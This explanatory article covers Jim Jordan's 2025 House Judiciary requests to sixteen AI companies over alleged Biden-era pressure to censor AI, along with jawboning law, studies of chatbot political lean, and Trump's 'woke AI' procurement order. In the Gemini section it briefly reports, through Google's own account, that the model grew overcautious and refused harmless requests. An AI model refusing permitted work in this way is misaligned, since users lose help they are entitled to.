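# Jim Jordan's 2025 House Judiciary investigation of alleged Biden-era censorship of AI

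## What did Jordan ask the sixteen companies for, and why those companies?

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the US House Judiciary Committee, asked sixteen technology companies for records of their dealings with the administration of Joe Biden, a Democrat who had left office that January. Jordan wanted to find out whether officials had pushed the companies into making their AI systems censor lawful speech. The letters went to Adobe, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

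Jordan asked about the conduct of officials, which is a separate question from whether chatbots lean left. A company can build a left-leaning model without hearing from anyone in the federal government. Officials can also ask a company to reduce bias in its products without threatening it.

### The committee and its earlier inquiry

The House Judiciary Committee oversees the Justice Department and handles legislation on the courts and on constitutional rights. Its claim to jurisdiction over AI comes from its *Rules of Procedure* (2025), under which one subcommittee covers civil liberties and "the effect of the regulation of artificial intelligence" on them. That wording gives the committee a stronger basis for examining what government does to AI companies than for supervising how the companies design their products.

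The House Judiciary Committee's *Authorization and Oversight Plan for the 119th Congress* (2025), drafted in February before the letters went out, lists the effect of AI on free speech among the subjects for the new two-year Congress. The same sentence says the committee will "continue to examine" the executive branch's collusion with large technology firms to censor Americans online. The committee already treated that collusion as an established fact when it took up AI, and the plan's first page credits the committee with defending free speech against a "Biden-Harris censorship regime".

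That verdict came out of a two-year inquiry. Republicans took control of the House in January 2023, and within weeks Jordan had subpoenaed the chief executives of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft over the removal of posts, particularly those about COVID-19. A subpoena is a formal order to produce records or testify, and the House can hold a person who defies one in contempt. By July 2023 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta faced that prospect. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had handed over more than 50,000 pages since February and made employees available for interviews (Fortune, 2023).

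The inquiry's best-known product was an August 2024 letter from Zuckerberg to Jordan. Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials, including some in the White House, had "repeatedly pressured" Facebook for months to take down certain COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. According to the Associated Press report that PBS (2024) carried, he called the pressure wrong and said Meta would push back if it happened again. His account deserves weight because he ran the company that was pressured, but it concerns posts that people wrote on Facebook during a pandemic. Jordan needed other evidence to show that officials had done the same with the output of AI models.

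Jordan had started asking about AI censorship in March 2024. NewsBusters' *Jordan Tells Google Parent Co. to Provide Info* (2024), an article on a conservative media-criticism site, describes a letter to a lawyer for Alphabet in which Jordan asked how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" companies to censor lawful speech in AI. He also wanted to interview the senior director of product for Gemini, Google's AI model, and the director of Google's Responsible Innovation team. In December 2024 the committee's staff published an interim report on AI, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The letters of March 2025, which put the same question to sixteen companies, are based on that report.

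### What the letters asked for

Each company received its own letter, and Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* reports the same terms for all of them. AppleInsider's *House Judiciary Committee subpoenas Apple over AI censorship* describes Apple's letter in some detail.

Jordan opened by saying that the committee was investigating to what extent the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies and other intermediaries to censor lawful speech. Under that wording, a company could be either a victim of government coercion or a willing participant in censorship, and each recipient had to answer without knowing which Jordan considered it to be.

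Jordan then gave his reasons, starting with the committee's conclusion that the administration had repeatedly pressured online platforms, and with what he described as efforts to "control AI to suppress speech". He reminded Apple that it was among the companies that had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and he singled out the mitigation of "harmful bias". He also cited Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to share information about how they trained certain powerful models. The order also directed the Justice Department to address algorithmic discrimination, the administration's term for unfair treatment of groups of people by automated systems. Jordan saw the order as a path to "direct government control of the AI market". He mentioned agreements by which some of the companies that had made the commitments gave the National Institute of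 Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after release. Finally, he cited the administration's April 2024 pledge to work with the European Union on making their approaches to AI governance compatible, which he took for an attempt to "backdoor the EU's AI regulations into the United States".

Most of this was already public, since the White House had announced the commitments and published the order. Jordan wanted the private emails and internal memos about the same events, where any threat from officials would appear.

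Jordan also gave a legislative purpose, as committees do, because the Supreme Court has tied Congress's power to investigate to its power to make laws. The committee said it needed to understand the administration's efforts in order to inform "legislative reforms to protect Americans' civil liberties". The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* repeats this wording from the committee's press release.

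The request itself, as Engadget quotes it, covered documents and communications about the "moderation, deletion, suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of anything that an AI model contains, takes in or produces. The same went for a training dataset, an algorithm, a system or a product. Within that subject Jordan asked for four classes of material:

- documents between the company and the US executive branch
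- documents between the company and foreign governments working in partnership with the United States
- documents between the company and any third party
- internal documents in which the company's staff discussed the executive branch, those governments or any third party

The requests covered 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025. That period ends on the day Biden left office but begins more than a year before he took office, so it includes the final year of Donald Trump's first administration. It also begins before Anthropic, one of the sixteen companies, was founded.

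Jordan's wording is extremely broad. A filter that stops ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from explaining how to build a bomb restricts a model's output, so documents about it fit the description. If OpenAI paid an outside firm to test the filter, its emails with that firm belong to the third-party class, even if no official ever heard of the test. The request would also cover an exchange with a contractor about deleting child abuse images from a training dataset, a newspaper's complaint that a model was reproducing its articles, and OpenAI's internal messages about that complaint. AppleInsider concluded that the request covered pretty much everything Apple had communicated about AI in five years. That is slightly exaggerated, since an email about the speed of a chip wouldn't fit the description, but it is close to accurate for a company whose main product is a chatbot.

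The press release made the request sound narrower. According to the Benton Institute's summary, Jordan was seeking documents and communications with the Biden administration on content moderation and suppression, which is roughly the first of the four classes. A request limited to that class would have been manageable for the companies and would still have given the committee the messages most likely to contain a threat. The internal documents are also fairly easy to justify, because an employee who felt threatened might have told only a colleague. The third-party class is harder to defend because it covers a great deal of ordinary safety and legal work that involved no official.

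Jordan gave the companies two weeks to respond, until 27 March 2025, and told them to treat his letters as formal notice to preserve any further records on the subject. A full answer by then was unlikely, since Meta had taken about five months to produce its 50,000 pages in the earlier inquiry. The preservation notice was more immediately useful because it warned the companies not to delete files that the committee might later subpoena.

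### Why those sixteen

The list seems odd at first for an inquiry into censorship. Engadget remarked that Adobe and Nvidia do not run speech platforms. Nvidia designs chips, and Adobe is best known for design software. The list also includes two foreign companies, Cohere from Canada and Stability AI from Britain.

The sixteen companies are exactly those that signed the voluntary commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, reported at the time in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies*. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).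 Apple joined these fifteen in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). Jordan made the connection himself when he cited Apple's pledge and dated the signings to between July 2023 and July 2024.

The most conspicuous absence was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but it had not signed the commitments, which is enough to explain the omission. Some press coverage suggested that Jordan had spared xAI because Musk was close to Trump, who was by then president again. That was a natural suspicion in March 2025, but Palantir received a letter even though its chairman, Peter Thiel, had given money to support Trump's 2016 campaign.

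Two weeks earlier, Jordan had also subpoenaed X Corp., the Musk company that runs the social network X. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) lists it among eight recipients. This is much weaker evidence of even-handedness than the match with the signatories, because Musk had little to fear from the subpoena. In the same announcement, the committee praised X for resisting court orders in Brazil and Australia, and said companies needed the subpoenas to disclose documents without foreign interference. The committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) shows that xAI itself was under a subpoena on foreign censorship by March 2026.

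Choosing only signatories has a drawback, because every company on the list had agreed to the White House's request. If officials did pressure AI companies, the most useful witness might be one that refused and could describe what happened next. If any company did refuse, Jordan did not write to it.

### Request or subpoena

Jordan sent the companies letters, but much of the coverage wrongly reported that he had subpoenaed them. Engadget and AppleInsider made this error, as did The Verge, whose article survives in a copy on the site techyes and mentions "letters accompanying the subpoenas". Four months later, Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* still reported that Jordan had subpoenaed sixteen companies.

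Jordan sent document requests, which are letters asking for records and do not by themselves legally compel an answer. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, an index of its correspondence, all sixteen entries for 13 March 2025 describe Jordan writing to a company "for information". The entry for 6 March reads "Subpoena to Alphabet", and the eight February orders on foreign censorship are also labelled as subpoenas. Some reporters described the requests correctly from the start. MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025) said that day that Jordan "wrote to" the companies, and Billy House's *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight* (2025), for Bloomberg, described letters to top executives. The confusion with subpoenas may have come from related inquiries, since Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft were all under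 recent subpoenas from Jordan when the AI letters arrived.

A company that did not reply by 27 March had not defied an order, so it could not be held in contempt.

Jordan could follow the letters with subpoenas almost on his own, because the committee's rules let the chair issue them without a vote. He had to consult Jamie Raskin of Maryland, the committee's senior Democrat, and show him a draft at least one calendar day ahead, but he did not need his consent. The House had also just renewed the Judiciary chair's subpoena and litigation authorities, according to a Congressional Research Service paper, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (Hudiburg, 2025). Jordan had already subpoenaed the chief executives of the five largest recipients in February 2023. His office said then that the committee had been approaching the companies since December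 and that they had "not adequately complied with our requests", a statement quoted in NTD's *Rep. Jim Jordan Threatens White House With Subpoenas Over Social Media Censorship*.

The companies said almost nothing in public. Neither Engadget nor AppleInsider printed a reply from any of the sixteen. Platformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or did not respond, but it had asked about different letters, which Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent in July 2025 to complain about how chatbots ranked Trump. Meta had defended itself publicly in the summer of 2023, with Stone's count of pages, but its chief executive then faced a possible contempt citation. Nobody at the sixteen companies faced one over AI in March 2025.

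## Does the evidence show that the Biden administration pressed companies to censor AI?

When Jordan sent his letters, the public evidence showed that the Biden administration had asked AI companies to test their models for bias and reduce it, and that one of Biden's most senior aides had talked of enforcing promises that the White House called voluntary. Nobody had published a case of an official threatening a company over a model's lawful output. Without such a case, the committee's staff relied on an inference about why the companies cooperated.

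### The committee's argument

In the December 2024 report, the staff distinguished two dangers. The first was the use of AI to censor people, with software that finds and removes posts far faster than human moderators can. The committee had already partly covered this in a February 2024 report on National Science Foundation grants for tools to identify misinformation. The second was censorship of AI itself, where a company trains or filters a model so that it won't produce certain lawful statements. Someone whose post disappears from Facebook can usually find out and publish it elsewhere, but a chatbot's user never sees the answer that a filter blocked. Jordan's letters were mainly about the second danger.

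The staff then went through the federal government's steps in AI policy. The main ones were:

- January 2023: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for companies
- July 2023: the White House obtained the first voluntary commitments
- October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI
- July 2024: NIST added a profile on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images
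- October 2024: Biden signed a national security memorandum that put NIST's AI Safety Institute in charge of arranging voluntary tests of advanced models

The staff argued that terms like "bias" and "misinformation" are vague enough for an official to apply them to opinions he dislikes. The staff also argued that "voluntary" meant little, because a company that refuses the White House faces an administration that can investigate it, sue it and write the rules for its industry, so it agrees out of fear. If that is right, officials could get what they wanted without making a threat.

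The report made four recommendations, which amount to keeping the government away from AI companies' decisions about speech:

- keep federal officials out of private decisions about algorithms and datasets that concern "misinformation" or "bias"
- stop federal funding of censorship-related research
- stop working with foreign bodies on AI regulation that leads to censorship of lawful speech
- avoid needless AI regulation that gives the government leverage over companies

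The advice against needless regulation makes sense even if no official ever threatened anyone, because an agency with fewer powers is less able to intimidate companies. The advice to keep officials out of all decisions about bias is harder to defend, because taken literally it would stop NIST from advising a company whose skin-cancer model misses tumours on dark skin.

### What the policies asked for

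The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the voluntary commitments, contains three promises about bias. The companies would look for "bias and discrimination" when they red-teamed their models, which means having testers attack a model to find its faults. They would also discuss fairness and bias in public reports on important new models and prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias. The word "misinformation" does not appear, and the text names no opinion, party or topic that a model should avoid. The closest it comes to addressing misinformation is a promise to develop watermarks or similar labels so that people can recognise AI-generated images and sound.

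The other phrase that worried Jordan, "algorithmic discrimination", does not appear in the companies' promises either. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the July 2023 announcement, where the phrase appears only in the White House's description of an earlier order to federal agencies.

Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* reported that the companies only had to report risks such as bias, not eliminate them. That is accurate for the full text of the commitments, but the White House went further in its July and September 2023 announcements, writing in both that the companies "commit to rolling out AI that mitigates" the dangers of bias and discrimination. Jordan was therefore right that the White House had asked for mitigation.

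The commitments had no legal force, but the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". This partly supports the staff's inference, since companies knew that regulation might follow. But it also weakens the inference, because a threat has to be conditional, and the White House said it wanted binding rules anyway and did not offer to drop them for companies that signed.

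The executive order did bind companies. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) and the results of red-team tests.

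Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, Biden's order required companies to report test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves and the use of software "to influence real or virtual events". The last phrase is vague, and a suspicious reader could take it to include political persuasion. The order also defined red-teaming to include searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so companies might eventually have had to send the government their results on bias. But the reporting requirement did not tell companies which outputs to change. Disinformation appears in the order's opening paragraph, among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could make worse.

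The wording that best supports the committee's case comes from the profile, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile lists twelve risks of generative AI, including "harmful bias" and threats to "information integrity". Its examples of bias involve race, gender, disability and language, such as image generators that show too few women when asked for pictures of judges. It does not discuss political slant as a form of bias. Its examples of false information include a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market.

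One of the many actions NIST suggests, however, is a filter against "inappropriate, harmful, false, illegal, or violent content". Most false or inappropriate speech is legal in the United States, so a federal agency did suggest that companies block some lawful speech, even though the same line also mentions child abuse images. NIST attached no penalty to ignoring the suggestion, described the framework as "intended for voluntary use", and named no belief that it considered false.

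The staff treated another line of the profile less fairly by cutting short a suggestion about tools that identify "patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation". The full suggestion is about software that analyses where content came from, detects anomalies in data and verifies digital signatures. Such software is mainly useful for catching forgeries.

Trump had already revoked the order when Jordan wrote to the companies. He did so on 20 January 2025, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and days later told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation did not release the companies from their voluntary commitments, which were separate from the order and which they had said they intended to keep until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

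### "Every lever"

On 21 July 2023, the day of the first signings, Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, told NPR that the administration would use "every lever that we have in the federal government to enforce these commitments". The interview is in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). His statement is the strongest public evidence of pressure on AI companies, because he was the president's top aide and because a plan to enforce the commitments implies that they were not purely voluntary.

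In his next sentence Zients said, "we do need legislation", and NPR noted that the White House had no exact outline for holding the companies to account. He made a similar remark in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), about "pulling every lever of the federal government to regulate and take action". Zients was asking Congress for more authority, so he evidently thought the administration had too little. But the companies still had reason to take him seriously, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that breaks its public promises, and federal agencies buy a great deal of software.

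His remark doesn't show pressure on speech, though. Zients was talking about all eight commitments, which include protecting models from theft and helping to fight cancer, and he did not mention what a chatbot should refuse to write. He also said it after the first seven companies had agreed, so it can't explain why they signed. Officials may have said something similar to them in private beforehand. Bloomberg Government reported that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had met many of the same executives in May and warned them that the industry was responsible for the safety of its products. Jordan's letters could have produced the notes and emails around that meeting.

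### The Google interview and Gemini's images

Only one episode in the staff's argument links federal policy to a particular model's output. In early February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that generated images of people. Users who asked for historical scenes received pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of non-white American Founding Fathers. Google suspended the feature within weeks.

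In April 2024 the committee interviewed a Google manager, who said external testing was the only commitment the company had not already been meeting. Committee staff wrote that federal contacts "may have" led to that testing and to the inaccurate images.

The claim about testing is plausible. Google promised at the White House to do something it had not been doing. Michigan Public also reported that Google and OpenAI would have their systems tested at a hacking convention that August "at the encouragement of the White House". This is fairly good evidence that the administration changed Google's behaviour in some way.

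The same interview makes the claim about the images less likely. If Google was already meeting every other commitment, it was working on harmful bias before the White House asked. External testing doesn't explain the images either, because testers look for faults in a model and report them, and Google still had to decide how to adjust Gemini.

Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave the company's account of that decision in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical context. Over time the model also became far more cautious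 than Google had intended and refused harmless requests.

Raghavan's account explains the error without any official being involved. It does not mention the government, but that proves little, since a company apologising for an embarrassing product had no reason to bring up its talks with the White House. OpenAI had made a similar adjustment before Google did, announcing in July 2022, a year before the commitments, that its image generator DALL-E 2 would show more diverse people when a user did not specify race or gender.

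The dates also rule out much of the staff's list. NIST published its profile five months after the images appeared. Biden had given the Commerce Department until late January 2024 to impose the reporting duty, only days before Google launched the feature. That leaves NIST's original framework, the commitments and whatever officials said in private. The commitments cover image models more powerful than DALL-E 2 and ask for bias tests, so a connection is possible. An internal Google message attributing the tuning to the commitments or to an official's complaint would establish it. The staff's use of "may have" suggests that they had not found such a message.

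### Coercion and persuasion

Jawboning is informal government pressure on a private company to change what speech it carries or produces. Much of it is legal. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not coerce it into suppressing someone's speech.

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the lists. The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because distributors could hardly ignore its thinly veiled threats. The case helps the committee because it means that calling a request voluntary doesn't make it legal.

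In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York financial regulator, had privately offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take an official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, any mention of consequences, and whether the company felt threatened.

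Murthy v. Missouri (2024) was about the Biden administration's contacts with social media platforms. Two states and five users sued over the removal of posts, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case. It did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought that White House officials had unlawfully pressured Facebook.

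Congress doesn't need standing to investigate, but the majority's reasoning is still a problem for the committee. The users had trouble tracing their injuries to officials partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials. Google likewise had its own reasons to want varied images.

Judged against these cases, the committee has documents for the first part of its argument. They show that officials asked companies to work on bias and had power over them, that Zients spoke of enforcement, and that Google agreed to external testing it had not been doing. The staff inferred that companies signed out of fear, that officials wanted to suppress particular views, and that officials' requests changed Gemini's output. The inference about fear is reasonable as a general worry about government, but if such fear were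 enough to prove coercion, almost any request from a regulator would count, and the Court has never adopted so broad a standard.

Jordan also asked about collusion, which is harder to challenge under the First Amendment because the amendment restrains the government and leaves companies free to set their own rules. The Supreme Court did say in Blum v. Yaretsky (1982) that the government can be responsible for a private decision if it gives "significant encouragement", but it has not explained clearly how much encouragement that takes.

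To prove coercion, a document would have to link a threat or an offer to lawful speech that an official wanted removed. One example would be an email in which an antitrust official told Google that its case would go more smoothly if Gemini stopped criticising the president's border policy. A message from a NIST scientist asking how often Gemini stereotypes nurses as women would not be proof of coercion. It would be harder to judge documents like those that divided the justices in Murthy, such as a White House aide's angry, repeated complaints about one of Gemini's answers while new AI rules were under discussion.

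## How did the probe fit into the fight over "woke AI", and who objected?

Critics use the label "woke AI" for AI models that they say favour progressive views. This accusation gave Jordan's letters much of their political appeal, though the letters did not depend on it being accurate. In July 2025 other Republican officials began to act on the accusation directly. Critics of those officials replied that they were putting AI companies under the kind of pressure that Jordan was investigating.

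### Do chatbots lean left?

Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers for slant. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, which respondents rated close to neutral on average.

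The researchers measured perceived bias. Their questions were largely about values, which reduces the risk that respondents mistook an unwelcome fact for bias, as people can. One was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, on grounds of fairness, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Respondents rated that answer as left-leaning, which seems right.

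OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests that autumn and reported much less bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, with a version of GPT-5 grading the answers. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias, but that figure is low partly because most people who use ChatGPT aren't asking about politics.

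Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested chatbots on 1,350 pairs of prompts that made opposing requests on the same topic. Anthropic used its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether a chatbot helped both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

*AI's Political Architecture* reports that when Hall and his colleagues repeated their survey in late summer 2025, respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. That makes Grok's score in Anthropic's test surprising, but the two results are compatible. Anthropic tested whether a chatbot will argue either side on request, while the survey tested which side it takes when someone asks it a question. A chatbot could write equally good essays for and against gun control and still favour gun control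 when a user asks what the country should do.

Hall, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, objects that the companies are grading themselves and that models' ratings often differ from those of real Americans. Anthropic partly anticipated this by having GPT-5 regrade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. That agreement doesn't help much if both models share a blind spot. The survey is better evidence of which way chatbots lean by default.

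### Why a lean does not show that officials caused it

A model can evidently acquire a left lean without a request from the White House. The simplest example is xAI, which did not sign the voluntary commitments. Musk has vowed to make Grok politically neutral, yet respondents in the first survey ranked xAI's models second for left-wing slant. Alibaba did not sign the commitments either.

Much of the lean probably comes from the text companies train their models on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three model families and used other AI models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones, depending on the dataset. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (r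 = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match).

A correlation across eight issues doesn't prove a cause. But one of the datasets, the Pile, dates from 2020, before Biden took office, and it already had about two and a half times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

Other researchers put more weight on post-training, the later stage in which a company teaches a model how to answer people. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven models before and after that stage and traces their geopolitical bias to it. The finding concerns attitudes to countries, so it may not apply to American party politics. If it does, the committee's theory becomes somewhat more plausible, because a company could most easily act on an official's complaint during post-training.

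Companies train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that these aims correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, a company that agreed to reduce harmful bias might end up with a more left-leaning model even though no official wanted one.

### Missouri and the chatbots that ranked Trump last

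In July 2025 Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which a free-speech group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism". In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) complained that three of the six, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Trump last. But his office's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, so Bailey may have accused Microsoft of something its chatbot hadn't done.

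Bailey's request was about as broad as Jordan's. It covered all documents about suppressing or down-ranking any input to "produce a deliberately curated response", and records explaining Trump's low rank. But its purpose was very different. Jordan asked what officials had done to the companies, while Bailey was an official asking companies to account for a political opinion. He told Microsoft that its conduct fell under Missouri's consumer-protection law, which he enforces, and suggested that it might lose a federal immunity for publishers. He asked for "voluntary compliance", but under Bantam Books that wording would not make a threat lawful.

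Two law professors told Platformer that the companies had a strong legal position. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that Bailey could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how chatbots rank Trump. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called his fraud theory "performatively ridiculous", but added that winning in court is often not the main purpose of such letters. Bailey might obtain emails in which employees insulted conservatives, for example, and use them to shame a company into changing its policies.

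Lakier and Douek were discussing Bailey's letters. Platformer's columnist made the connection to Jordan, calling the use of embarrassing documents his "exact playbook". The comparison is fair for one part of Jordan's AI request, the internal messages. But Congress has a legitimate interest in learning whether federal officials violated the First Amendment, while Bailey had no comparable reason to ask why a chatbot gave unfavorable answers about a president.

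Kazaryan and Haek of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, also accused Bailey of jawboning. They pointed out that he had been a leading plaintiff against the Biden administration in the case that became Murthy v. Missouri. The libertarian magazine Reason noted that his office gave no examples of the "radical rhetoric" about America's founding that it attributed to chatbots.

Bailey responded that he was protecting consumers, because companies advertise their chatbots as neutral when they are not. His argument would be more convincing if he had chosen a question with a factual answer instead of a ranking of presidents, which is a matter of opinion.

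### What Trump's order requires

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order on the AI that the federal government buys. The text, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that developers have built according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
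- **Ideological neutrality:** a model should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump gave Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers as an example of the problem. A vendor that breaks the contract terms and does not correct the fault within a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. But Trump also told officials to give vendors latitude and to let them disclose their ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

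The details came in December from Russell Vought, the White House budget director. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to ask every vendor of a language model for its acceptable-use policy, technical documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies that want more assurance may also ask about:

- system prompts, especially how they tell a model to handle uncertain or disputed information
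- the types of output that safety filters restrict
- the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- changes that the company made to comply with foreign regulations

Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. He exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires after two years unless his office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May.

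Some of this closely resembles what the Biden White House had asked for. Vought lists red-teaming for bias among the things an agency may ask about, and the companies that signed the voluntary commitments had promised to do that. The two administrations had different biases in mind. Biden's officials worried mostly about unfair treatment by race, sex or disability, whereas Trump named "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make AI unreliable. The staff's complaint that "bias" is vague applies equally to "ideological dogmas".

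### May the government set conditions on what it buys?

In the December 2024 report, the committee's staff said the government should not make federal funding conditional on an AI company's policies for its models' outputs. Seven months later, a Republican president made federal purchases conditional on outputs, which is the basis for the main charge of inconsistency against the Republican campaign.

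The defence is that the government, like any buyer, may specify what it buys. Trump wrote that the government should be wary of regulating how AI models work in the private market, but that it had a duty not to buy models that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Vought's guidance likewise did not cover private uses of AI. If the tax service wants a chatbot to help people file their returns, it can reasonably insist that the chatbot not lecture them about politics. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The staff may also have been thinking of grants rather than purchases.

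Critics can reply that the order covers how companies develop a model, and a company often sells the same model to agencies and the public. If it retrains that model to satisfy an agency, the public gets the changed version too. The contracts can also be large. That July, as Platformer noted, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI won defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, although the exemption for national security systems may cover much of that work. Trump also went beyond purchasing by encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

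In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that American groups taking federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can probably demand a neutral chatbot for its own work but can't use the contract to change ChatGPT for everyone. A vendor could leave the public version unchanged by writing a system prompt only for agencies, and Vought's guidance mentions customisable instructions of this kind.

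The buyer's defence therefore works if agencies apply the order narrowly. Even then, it does not fully answer the charge of inconsistency. The staff's underlying worry was that companies will do what a powerful government wants, and a large customer has power over its suppliers. The charge is fairer against Republicans as a group than against Jordan, whose committee did not write the order.

### Did the companies change their models?

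Several companies worked on political neutrality in 2025. Discussing its Llama models, Meta said that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated topics, and treated this as a fault to correct. OpenAI said it ran its October neutrality test because ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective. In November Anthropic argued that a chatbot which favours one side fails to respect its users' independence. It had just revised Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions.

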